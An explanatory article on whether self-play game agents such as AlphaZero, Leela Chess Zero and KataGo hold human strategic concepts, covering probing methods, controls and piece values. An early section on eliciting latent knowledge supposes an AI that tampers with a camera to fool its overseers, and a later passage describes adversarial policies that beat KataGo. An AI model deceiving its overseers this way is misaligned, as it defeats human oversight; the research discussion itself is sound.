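# Human strategic concepts in chess and Go agents trained by self-play

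## Self-play agents and what it means for a network to hold a concept

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are programs that play board games better than any human. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), Leela Chess Zero plays chess, and KataGo plays Go. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. The networks learned by self-play, which means each trained only on games its program played against itself.

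People have developed a vocabulary for these games over centuries. Chess players talk about material (the combined value of a side's remaining pieces) and king safety. Go players talk about ladders, which are forced chases across the board, and about whether a group of stones is alive. Researchers have studied whether networks that were never trained on human games still come to represent these ideas, both by examining the numbers inside them and by searching for positions where the programs make serious mistakes.

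### Why ask it of AlphaZero

Researchers had already found human-looking features in other networks. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists some examples, including single neurons in an image classifier that respond to mountain tops or snow, and information about syntax in language models. It also gives two reasons why such findings might not carry over to other systems. First, the networks had learned from human-made data, and the classifiers were trained with human categories as labels, so the human concepts found in them may have come from the data and labels. Second, none of the networks outperformed people, and they may have been legible because they were relatively simple.

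Neither objection applies to AlphaZero, which trained without human data and plays at a superhuman level. McGrath and colleagues conclude that if human concepts appear in AlphaZero, they will probably appear elsewhere too.

Readers have fair grounds for hesitating to generalise from AlphaZero. Its network is superhuman when combined with a search procedure, but the concepts in question would be in the network alone. Chess is also a small, closed world in which the human and the program share the board, the rules and the aim. If learners converge on the same ideas anywhere, they should do so in chess, so a failure to converge there would be more surprising than a success.

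The question matters outside board games because of a problem alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some sequences would tamper with the camera. To predict the faked video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, so the humans would like to ask it directly whether the diamond is still in the room.

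Christiano and colleagues consider training a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers such questions from the predictor's internal state. A reporter might be a direct translator, which finds whatever corresponds to the diamond's location and converts it into the human's terms, or a human simulator, which computes what a person would conclude from watching the video. If the human labels contain no mistakes, both give the same answers on all the training examples, but their answers differ when someone fakes the video well enough to fool a person.

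A direct translator needs something in the network that corresponds to the human's concept. In one of the report's examples, the human thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what occupies each point in space. That case is easy because the human's idea is a simple function of the predictor's record. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's notice announcing the work, describes the general problem of learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Asking a chess network whether White's king is safe raises the same problem in a much smaller system.

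### Two expectations about what capable learners share

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the mapping will usually exist. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have compact summaries containing everything relevant to events far away, human concepts are mostly such summaries, and a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones. For example, a gas's temperature, volume and amount are nearly enough to predict what it will do to a distant piston, without knowing the position of every molecule.

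Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that makes part of this precise. Take two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ through a hidden variable of their own, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. When can Alice be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he happens to use? The answer is that Λ_A must satisfy two conditions:

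- Mediation: given Λ_A, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ_A, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. The gas's temperature satisfies both conditions, because either chunk is enough to determine it, and once it is known, neither chunk provides any further information about the other.

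The proof is short. Bob's variable also mediates between X₁ and X₂, so all the information they share must pass through it. Redundancy makes Alice's variable part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines hers. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's guarantee must hold for both choices, which is exactly what redundancy requires. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result also holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

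The theorem guarantees less for chess than one might like. It assumes that the agents agree in their predictions, but a grandmaster and AlphaZero will often disagree about who is winning. It is also far from obvious that king safety meets the redundancy condition, since half of a chessboard may not be enough to tell whether a king is safe. Without these conditions there is no guarantee, because, as Wentworth and Lorell say, two models can make the same predictions with radically different internal structures. They do think that convergence is common in practice, and they point to how easily babies learn a new word from a handful of examples.

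The opposing view is that a learner's categories may be foreign to ours. Christiano and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, which never refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which a human would not recognise the internal machinery as an abstraction at all. They think a large language model might work mostly with human concepts, or might do some of its thinking in quite alien ways, and that networks might become harder to understand as they surpass human ability. Chess and Go programs surpassed it years ago, so they offer an early look at whether this happens.

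### The self-play loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the AlphaZero procedure. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. The policy head produces **p**, a probability for each possible next move. The value head produces v, an estimate of the game's result, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Training runs in a loop.

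1. Set θ at random. The network's first outputs are meaningless, and the first games are close to random play.
2. Before each move, run a tree search (Monte Carlo tree search, in full). A single step of it, called a visit, follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into its estimates for the moves that led there. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in training.
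3. Choose a move with probability proportional to the visits it received, and carry on to the end of the game. The rules then give the result z.
4. Adjust θ so that, for positions from these games, v moves closer to z and **p** moves closer to **π**, the distribution of moves that the search arrived at.
5. Play more games with the adjusted network.

The search has to divide its visits between moves that look good and moves it has barely tried. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, which follows AlphaZero closely here. At each point in the tree, the search picks the move c with the largest value of

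V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total visits to all the moves) / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average evaluation found behind the move so far, P(c) is the policy head's probability for it, and N(c) is the number of visits it has had. Suppose the moves in a position have had 100 visits between them. Move A has V = 0.5, P = 0.6 and 80 visits, so it scores about 0.58. Move B looks worse, with V = 0.3 and P = 0.2, but it has had only 4 visits and scores 0.74. The next visit goes to B. If B keeps looking bad, its score will soon sink below A's.

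Step 4 minimises a single quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a policy **p** that differs from the search's choices **π**, and the third, scaled by a constant c, discourages large values in θ. Because the search has looked ahead, **π** is normally a better guide than **p**. As the network learns to match **π**, it gains some of the benefit of that look-ahead, so the next search starts from better guesses and play improves. The formula has no terms for material or king safety. If the network comes to represent them, it is presumably because doing so helps it predict results or match the search.

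For chess, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps on 44 million games, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. After about four hours it overtook Stockfish, the strongest conventional program they tested, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish. Stockfish at the time scored positions by adding up weighted features that humans had written into it, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero had no such list, and it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

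Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Its networks are public, unlike AlphaZero's, so outside researchers can examine their internals. Wu's KataGo is also open-source. Its original training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and produced about 4.2 million games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes its framework from AlphaZero and treats KataGo as its closest practical precedent.

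"AlphaZero" refers more to a training method than to a single player. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Any concept that researchers find in the chess network therefore belongs only to that network.

### What humans still supply

AlphaZero trained without human games, but its designers still supplied other information, which Silver and colleagues list. They gave it the complete rules, which the search uses to determine the position after each move and when a game is over. The network's inputs and outputs are grids shaped like the board, with a separate input grid for each type of chess piece and further inputs for castling rights and repeated positions. The designers scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves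 in each game, and they cut off very long games (scoring them as draws in chess and shogi). They also chose the size of the network, the number of visits and the rest of the training settings. None of this describes strategy, though a network that receives knights and bishops on separate grids does not have to learn that they are different pieces.

Wu trained KataGo from random play with no outside game data, but he gave it more help by adding some hand-built inputs, including markers for stones with few liberties and stones that a ladder can capture. He also trained the network to predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. Finding that KataGo's network represents one of those hand-built inputs would be weak evidence that it discovered the concept itself.

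### The rules of Go, and one small position

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves the player's own stones without a liberty, unless the move captures something. A further rule prevents endless repetition. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, typically gets 7.5 extra points.

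The diagram shows the top-left corner of the board. X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point. We assume that White's stones connect to a strong position outside the corner.

```
     A  B  C  D  E
1    .  .  .  X  O
2    X  X  X  X  O
3    O  O  O  O  O
```

Black has one group of five stones, whose liberties are A1, B1 and C1. If Black moves first and plays B1, two separate holes remain at A1 and C1, which Go players call eyes. White cannot play at A1, because a stone there would have no liberties and would capture nothing while Black still has C1. White cannot play at C1 for the same reason. The group is alive because White would have to play both moves at once to capture it.

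Now suppose White moves first and plays B1. If Black answers at A1, White fills the last liberty at C1 and captures the whole group. If Black answers at C1, White does the same at A1. If Black leaves the corner alone, White adds a stone at A1. Black can then capture the two White stones by playing C1, but this opens a space of only two points. White plays back into it at B1 and Black cannot make two eyes there, so the group is dead even though all its stones are still on the board.

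In both versions, Black's group has the same two liberties right after the move at B1, so counting liberties does not distinguish the living group from the dead one. Whether a group is alive depends on what happens under correct play, and human players use the word "alive" and a pattern (two eyes) to avoid calculating it each time. They also call a group alive before its eyes are finished if its owner can always prevent capture by answering correctly. For example, with four empty points in a row along the edge instead of three, Black's group would already be alive, because Black could wait for White to take one of the middle points and then take the other.

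### Three things "holding a concept" can mean

To test for a concept, researchers first write it as a function that gives each position a number or a yes-or-no answer. Saying that a network "has" the concept could then mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Holding a concept could mean that the concept can be read from the network's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given position. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to predict the concept. A probe can succeed even when the network hasn't learned the concept. AlphaZero's input already has one grid for each type of piece, so a weighted sum of the raw input, with nine points for each queen, five for each rook and so on, gives the exact material balance. A probe's success is evidence of learning when it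 predicts the concept better from the activations than from the input. McGrath and colleagues make this comparison, and many of their concepts pass.

Holding a concept could mean that the network uses it, so that its choice of moves or its evaluation depends on the concept. A layer can contain information that later layers don't use, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The more direct test is to intervene on the activations, for example by changing them as if the king were less safe, and see whether the outputs change accordingly. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out use, because the network might store the concept in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover.

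Finally, it could mean that the whole program, including its search, plays as if it understood the concept. In the corner position above, looking a few moves ahead is enough to find B1 for either side, so a program could play there every time even if its network represented nothing like an eye.

An agent can play well in general and still misplay some positions that fall under a concept. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. The opponent wins by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group, yet it loses to human amateurs. KataGo judges life and death well enough to beat professionals, so it would be odd to say that it has no concept of a living group. Its concept may differ slightly from the human one, matching it on nearly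 every position that self-play produces but not on ring-shaped groups.

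## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

Much of the evidence about human concepts inside AlphaZero comes from linear probes that McGrath and colleagues fitted to its chess network. They fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, thousands in all, to see how deep in the network each concept becomes readable. They released the work in 2021 and published a shorter version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022.

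### The network, the concepts and the positions

AlphaZero's chess network is a stack of 20 blocks. Each block takes the activations from the block below, computes an adjustment and adds it on:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z₀ is the input, z_d is the set of activations at depth d, and the policy and value heads both take z₂₀ as input. Each depth above the input has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, or 256 for each square of the board. Because blocks add to the activations instead of replacing them, what an early block computes usually stays available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, slightly longer than the original AlphaZero, and studied it without its tree search.

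McGrath and colleagues took some of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which scores features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space separately and then combines the scores into a total. They used both the separate scores and the total as concepts. They wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. Some of these are facts about the position, such as whether the player to move is in check, whether the opponent could checkmate that player in one move, or whether that player can capture the opponent's queen.

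Defining the concepts in code makes them precise but also narrows them. Stockfish's king safety score depends on factors such as how many pieces attack the squares around the king and how well the pawns shelter it. A grandmaster considers much more when judging whether a king is safe. A probe that recovers Stockfish's score therefore recovers a programmer's approximation of the human concept.

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a large archive of recorded games. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 positions to fit the probes, 30,000 to tune them and another 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sets so that the concept was present in half the positions. Some concepts are rare, and the smallest balanced training set had 50,363 positions.

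### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a concept c that takes numerical values, the probe at depth d is

g(z_d) = **w** · z_d + b

where **w** holds one weight for each of the 16,384 activations and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the same sum passes through a function that squashes it to between 0 and 1, and the probe's answer is yes if the output is above one half. Fitting the probe means choosing **w** and b to minimise

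average of (g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ‖**w**‖₁

The first part of the loss is the probe's squared error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty makes the probe sparse because it pushes a weight to exactly zero unless that weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained.

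For numerical concepts the score is r², calculated on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose that a layer has only three activations, and that fitting has produced the weights 1, −1 and 0, with b = 0. Here is how the probe would do on four test positions.

| Position | Activations | Probe's output | Concept's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
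| A | 0, 1, 4 | −1 | −2 |
| B | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe is off by 1 on A and on D, so its squared errors add up to 2. The true values average 0.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 6.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25 = 13. So r² = 1 − 2/13, or about 0.85. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always output 0.5 would score 0.

For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1. Random guessing gets half of a balanced test set right and scores 0, while a probe with 90% accuracy scores 0.8. This scale has the same end points as r², but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing as an r² of 0.8.

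### What a probe has to beat

Every concept here is a function of the board, so the input already determines whether, for example, the king is in check. The network's layers cannot add information about the concept, but they can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. McGrath and colleagues interpret a rise in r² from one layer to the next as meaning that more of the information about the concept has become accessible to linear functions.

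A white rook on e1 gives check to a black king on e8 if no piece stands between them. A weighted sum of the raw input gives the rook on e1 the same weight wherever the black king is and whatever stands in the way, so it can't identify checks in general. If a weighted sum of the activations at some depth can identify them, the earlier blocks have combined information about the rook, the king and the empty squares between them.

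McGrath and colleagues compare how well a linear probe predicts a concept from each layer with how well it predicts the concept from the raw input. Simple piece counts and the material balance can't show an improvement over the input because they are already weighted sums of it.

They also probed the untrained network. A network with random weights turns the board into thousands of new numbers, and a few of those will happen to be useful combinations of pieces and squares. A probe could therefore do better on block 5 than on the input even if the network had never been trained. Comparing the same layer before and after training removes this effect.

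They also fitted probes to random labels instead of a concept, and these scored zero everywhere. I think this is the least demanding of the controls.

A random label for one position does not help predict the label of another, so even a probe that memorised all its training positions would score zero on the test set.

### What the probes found

For many concepts, probe scores are low on the input and in the untrained network. In the trained network, they rise quickly over the early blocks and then level off, usually after about block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that the later blocks either select a move or compute features that aren't on their list.

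Stockfish's total score is among the concepts that probes predict most accurately. In the trained network, its r² is above 0.75 from block 10 onwards, so the probe's typical error is less than half what it would be if the probe always output the average. But the total score is also the concept that tells us least about how the network evaluates positions. AlphaZero was trained to predict who will win, and Stockfish's total estimates who is winning. Any two accurate evaluators will largely agree on that, even if they use quite different methods.

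The partial scores are more informative for this reason. For example, the r² for king safety rises sharply during training. The raw input is the same at every checkpoint, so the rise must come from changes in what the network computes. King safety also combines attackers, pawn cover and the king's location, which makes it hard to approximate by adding up points for individual pieces.

The score for "could the opponent checkmate in one move?" keeps rising through the whole network, with no plateau at block 10. Answering this question correctly requires checking whether any of the opponent's possible moves gives checkmate, and McGrath and colleagues take the result as a sign that the network does some one-step planning. Probes can also recover whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess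 Transformer* (2026), the plots also show the bishop pair (a player still having both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop) most clearly in middle to late layers, very late in training.

Some concepts become harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations later in training or in later layers. Stockfish's threats score, which covers things like undefended pieces under attack, at first becomes easier to predict as training goes on, then harder. Its material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Imbalance, a score for particular combinations of pieces, can be predicted from early layers but not from the last block. It also has almost no weight when McGrath and colleagues try to predict the value head's output from Stockfish's concepts.

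The fading has at least two possible explanations. The network may develop more accurate versions of the concepts than Stockfish's formulas, such as its crude threats score, and so agree with those formulas less. Alternatively, the network may use a concept in its early blocks and then drop it to make room for information about which move to play. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true. In either case, a low probe score in a late layer is poor evidence that the network never had the concept.

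The probe predicts several of the custom pawn concepts poorly throughout. It would be surprising if a network this strong ignored pawn structure, so the probe may be at fault, for reasons discussed below.

### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10, where the probe is most accurate. They selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, or about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's output was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The 2022 version describes the capture as a recapture in the middle of an exchange.

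The explanation probably lies in how the two programs search. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces on the board, so it includes the full value of a Black queen that is about to be captured. This rarely hurts Stockfish's play, because its search looks further ahead during an exchange and applies the evaluation after the captures are over. In AlphaZero's search, a visit can end halfway through an exchange, and the network then has to evaluate the position as it stands. Ignoring the coming capture would make that evaluation inaccurate and distort the search, so training should push the network to take the capture into account.

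If that's right, the probe's largest errors occur in positions that AlphaZero's network evaluates more accurately than the Stockfish formula the probe is trained to predict. It would also limit r² for some concepts, because r² could only reach 1 if the network represented Stockfish's errors as well as its accurate evaluations.

McGrath and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and 12 positions chosen for their extreme errors can't support a much stronger claim. If the hypothesis is right, positions in which Black can capture White's queen should produce the same kind of error in Black's favour, which would be easy to check on a larger scale.

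### Can a probe find the wrong thing?

A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Suppose the only aspect of king safety that AlphaZero's network computed was how many enemy pieces can reach the area around the king. A probe for king safety would still score fairly well, because in most games a king with many attackers nearby is in danger. The baselines offer some protection, since they would also detect a correlate that was already readable from the input or the untrained network. The network must therefore have learned to compute whatever the probe found, but this may not be quite the same as the human concept.

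A high but imperfect score, such as an r² of 0.8, could mean that the network represents the human concept with some noise, or equally that it represents a closely related concept perfectly, as KataGo may do with living groups. The average score over 30,000 ordinary positions would look the same in both cases.

The probes also do not test whether the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues deliberately used only correlations, because the causal methods they knew of would have required assuming a model of the network's inner workings, and that model might have been wrong.

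Sparsity creates the opposite risk, that the probe will miss a concept the network represents. A network might mark doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file) by raising one activation on each square where such a pawn stands. Although this encoding is simple, the probe would need a weight for almost every square, and the penalty grows with each one. A concept spread across the board in this way can therefore score lower than one the network has gathered into a few activations. McGrath and colleagues chose λ by testing which value predicted best, which should reduce the problem, but they still list it as a weakness of the method.

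The bishop pair is an example. A player with two bishops almost always has the pair, and a probe can count bishops by giving equal weight to each of the 64 squares of the bishop grid. In principle, it could therefore detect the concept nearly perfectly from the raw input. If the concept becomes clearest in the middle to late layers, that may be partly because the network has condensed 64 scattered numbers into a few, which reduces the probe's penalty. This would be a real change in the representation, but it would not show that the network had discovered that two bishops work well together.

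Humans also supplied the positions and the list of concepts, and the method can only find concepts that chess programmers and researchers thought to write down. Repeated successes show that many human concepts are present in the network, but not what share of its knowledge they make up. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a response on the Alignment Forum, praises the work but raises the related worry that it will be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably write concepts as code. Chess is unusual because engine programmers had already spent decades writing its concepts as code.

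The choice of positions matters because concepts occur together at different rates in different kinds of games. Human players castle early, avoid certain openings and resign lost games, and these habits affect which features appear together. AlphaZero's network learned from self-play games, so a probe fitted to human games may rely on patterns that are rare in the positions the network trained on. The probe also gives no information about positions that AlphaZero reaches but humans don't. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) uses the same probing method but avoids this problem by taking its positions from games between checkpoints of the agents under study. It covers only four concepts, with 250,000 positions that contain each concept and 250,000 that don't.

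### Looking for concepts without a list

McGrath and colleagues also tried an unsupervised method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to avoid relying on a fixed list of concepts. The method finds recurring patterns in the activations, which researchers then try to interpret.

For a given layer, each square of each position has 256 numbers. Stack these rows for N positions and the result is a table Z with 64N rows and 256 columns. The method then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

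Z ≈ ΩF, with no negative entries in Ω or F

Each row of F is a factor, a pattern across the 256 numbers. Each row of Ω gives the amount of each factor on one square. Because no entry in F or Ω is negative, factors can add but never cancel, which tends to make them easier to interpret. A researcher can shade each square of a chessboard by the amount of one factor, look at many positions, and try to guess what the shading represents. For example, if the shading always fell on the squares a bishop could move to, the factor would be easy to name.

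McGrath and colleagues could interpret several factors, including some that seem to follow threats and the opponent's possible moves. This supports the probing results, because the method finds factors without being given concepts to look for. But they could not explain most of the factors in the later layers, and many concept scores level off or fall. They concluded that their concepts mainly describe the earlier part of the network and that the later part will need new techniques.

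The evidence for human concepts is much stronger for the first half of AlphaZero's network than for the second. The later layers could contain many ideas that no human has had. They could also be doing something routine, such as converting an evaluation into move probabilities, or they could contain familiar ideas in a form that neither method detects.

Newer tools may help with that last possibility. A network can store more features than it has activations by letting them overlap, which makes any single activation hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders try to undo the overlap by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) discusses this family of methods and notes that a related one, the cross-layer transcoder, has revealed tactical concepts in a chess network.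 A person still has to interpret the dictionary entries.

### The same question in other chess networks

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) did not have access to AlphaZero's network, so in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* they repeated the concept detection on large open-source chess networks of comparable strength. Their results were similar to those for AlphaZero, which makes it less likely that the findings depend on peculiarities of DeepMind's training run. McGrath and colleagues had also produced their plots for a second AlphaZero network, trained from a different random start.

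Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a more pessimistic result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They used expert-labelled positions to probe a large chess network for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Their best probes reached accuracies of up to about 85% in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On McGrath's scale, this is a fall from about 0.7 to between 0 and 0.3. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations become less like human concepts as they become more useful for winning.

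This is more a contrast to the AlphaZero study than a failed replication, because the network has a different architecture and learned from positions evaluated by Stockfish, without any self-play. The main results also lack comparisons with the raw input and with an untrained network, which make McGrath's scores interpretable. Without them, it's unclear how much of the 85% reflects anything the network learned, since layer 2 is very close to the input. "Alien" also seems a strong word for the decline, since a network that has to output a move might well stop carrying a general description of the position once it has used it.

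*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, which studies a self-play agent for the board game Hex, found that long-term concepts are easiest to read in the middle layers and short-term ones in the final layers, so concepts don't necessarily fade with depth in every game.

Leela Chess Zero provides more direct evidence about what late layers do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations at each of the network's 15 layers through the policy head, skipping the remaining layers. This produced move preferences for each depth, which they used as separate players in games against one another. The player that used only the input had a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 by layer 5, 1,082 by layer 10, and 2,268 for the complete network. The network's ranking of legal moves is also almost unrelated to its final ranking until the last few layers.

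This fits McGrath's suggestion that a network selects its move in the later blocks, but it calls for some caution because the policy head was trained on the last layer's output. An early layer may contain a lot of useful chess information in a form the policy head can't use. In that case, the layer's low rating understates what it has computed.

Sandmann and colleagues also used Stockfish 8's concepts, but they measured which concepts each layer's preferred moves promote. The late layers increasingly favour safe play over aggression. A chess player would easily understand that preference, yet it appears in the part of the network where the concept probes and unsupervised factors were least informative for AlphaZero.

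## The order in which AlphaZero learns material, king safety and openings

The probes also show roughly when each concept appears in the network, because McGrath and colleagues fitted them to many checkpoints. Training ran for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions from recent self-play games. After every 1,000 steps, the program began generating games with the latest network. For many concepts, they found that the probe's score stays low in every layer until about 32,000 steps and then rises quickly with depth. That is only about 3% of the way through training, but the network had already processed about 131 million positions, counting repeats.

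Probes can't show when the network learned about material, because the material balance can already be read from the raw input at step 0. They also don't show whether a concept is related to the network's estimate of who is winning. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran another regression on the value head's output.

### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts

The regression predicts the value head's output v from a list of human concepts:

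v̂ = tanh(**w** · **c** + b)

Here **c** holds the concepts' values in a given position, **w** holds one weight per concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, which is also the range of v. For each checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the average absolute difference between v̂ and v over 100,000 positions. Unlike a probe, this regression takes the concepts as its inputs.

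They used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, space, threats and king safety. They divided each by its standard deviation, so that a typical difference in material counts as much as a typical difference in king safety. A concept's weight is then how much the sum inside the tanh changes when that concept's score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

Suppose that at some checkpoint the weight on material is 0.8 and all other weights, including the one on king safety, are 0. If the player to move is one standard deviation ahead in material and one behind in king safety, the predicted evaluation is tanh(0.8), or about 0.66. If the weight on king safety later grows to 0.3 while the weight on material stays the same, the prediction for this position falls to tanh(0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.46, because the exposed king now counts against the player.

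The weights need careful interpretation because the concepts are correlated. An extra rook usually brings extra mobility, for example, so the regression has to split their shared effect between two weights. A concept's weight may be near zero only because the other concepts already account for its contribution. A large weight doesn't prove that the network computes the concept either, since the evaluation might depend on something else that varies with it.

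### Material first, other concepts later

In their 2021 version, McGrath and colleagues put the rise of material at about 16,000 training steps, and that of king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. In the 2022 version, which adds error bars from three training runs, the first signs of all four appear earlier.

| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | No concept's weight reliably differs from zero |
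| 2,000 | The weights on material and space first differ from zero |
| After 8,000 | The weights on king safety, threats and mobility first differ from zero |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onwards | The weights on king safety, threats and mobility rise substantially, and so do many probe scores |
| 128,000 | Piece values are close to the textbook ones |

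The two versions differ less than their dates suggest, because a weight can be too small to matter much and still be reliably different from zero, especially after averaging over several runs. Both versions put material ahead of king safety, threats and mobility, and show the weights on those three growing from about 32,000 steps.

The probe scores and the weights rise at about the same time, so information about a concept such as king safety seems to become readable at about the point where the network's evaluation starts to vary with it. This timing is useful to know because neither rise guarantees the other. The network could have computed king safety long before its evaluation responded to it.

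The weight of Stockfish's space score appears alongside that of material, even though space is a positional measure and human teachers introduce it well after the values of the pieces. The weight of imbalance becomes noticeable at 32,000 steps and then quickly returns to about zero.

### What the pieces are worth

McGrath and colleagues ran the same regression with only five inputs: the differences between the two players in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They kept only positions where at least one of these differed. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight puts the results on the scale that beginners learn, where a pawn is worth 1, knights and bishops 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The network's values approach the conventional ones after 128,000 steps.

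This is a fairly strong result, because the training didn't include any piece values. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports similar values using a different target, the result of the game. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues fitted a linear model to AlphaZero's self-play games, played at one second per move, to predict who won from the differences in piece counts. They caution against treating their values as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games are less diverse than human games and differ from them in length.

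A less familiar scale appears in *PAWN* (2026), which values a piece by removing it and measuring how much a chess engine's evaluation changes.

| Source | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| *PAWN* | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

The low values for the rook and queen probably come from the scale of the evaluation. Recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluations to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A player who has lost a knight is already likely to lose the game, so each further loss of material changes the expected result less.

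The tanh in McGrath's regression accounts for this flattening. If a pawn adds 0.2 to the sum inside the tanh and a queen adds 1.8, the queen is worth nine pawns. But in an otherwise even position, the pawn moves the predicted result by about 0.20 and the queen by about 0.95. The same network could therefore value a queen at nine pawns or just under five, depending on whether the researcher measures before or after applying the tanh. The textbook values are one reasonable summary of AlphaZero's evaluation, but the network need not store them.

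AlphaZero's piece values also change with the rules. Tomašev and colleagues found values similar to those in standard chess when they removed castling, but quite different values in variants where pawns have more ways to move. This is good evidence that the values reflect the game AlphaZero is playing.

### What Kramnik saw in the games

Besides the regressions, evidence about the order comes from Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of McGrath's co-authors. He read games between checkpoints from a single training run and gave his assessment before seeing the other results. The games came from three pairings of checkpoints, with 100 games per pairing.

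In the first pairing, the 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik thought that the weaker version evaluated material only crudely. It misjudged what the pieces were worth in complicated positions, entered bad exchanges and lost because it was behind in material. The stronger version evaluated material reliably and could exploit these mistakes.

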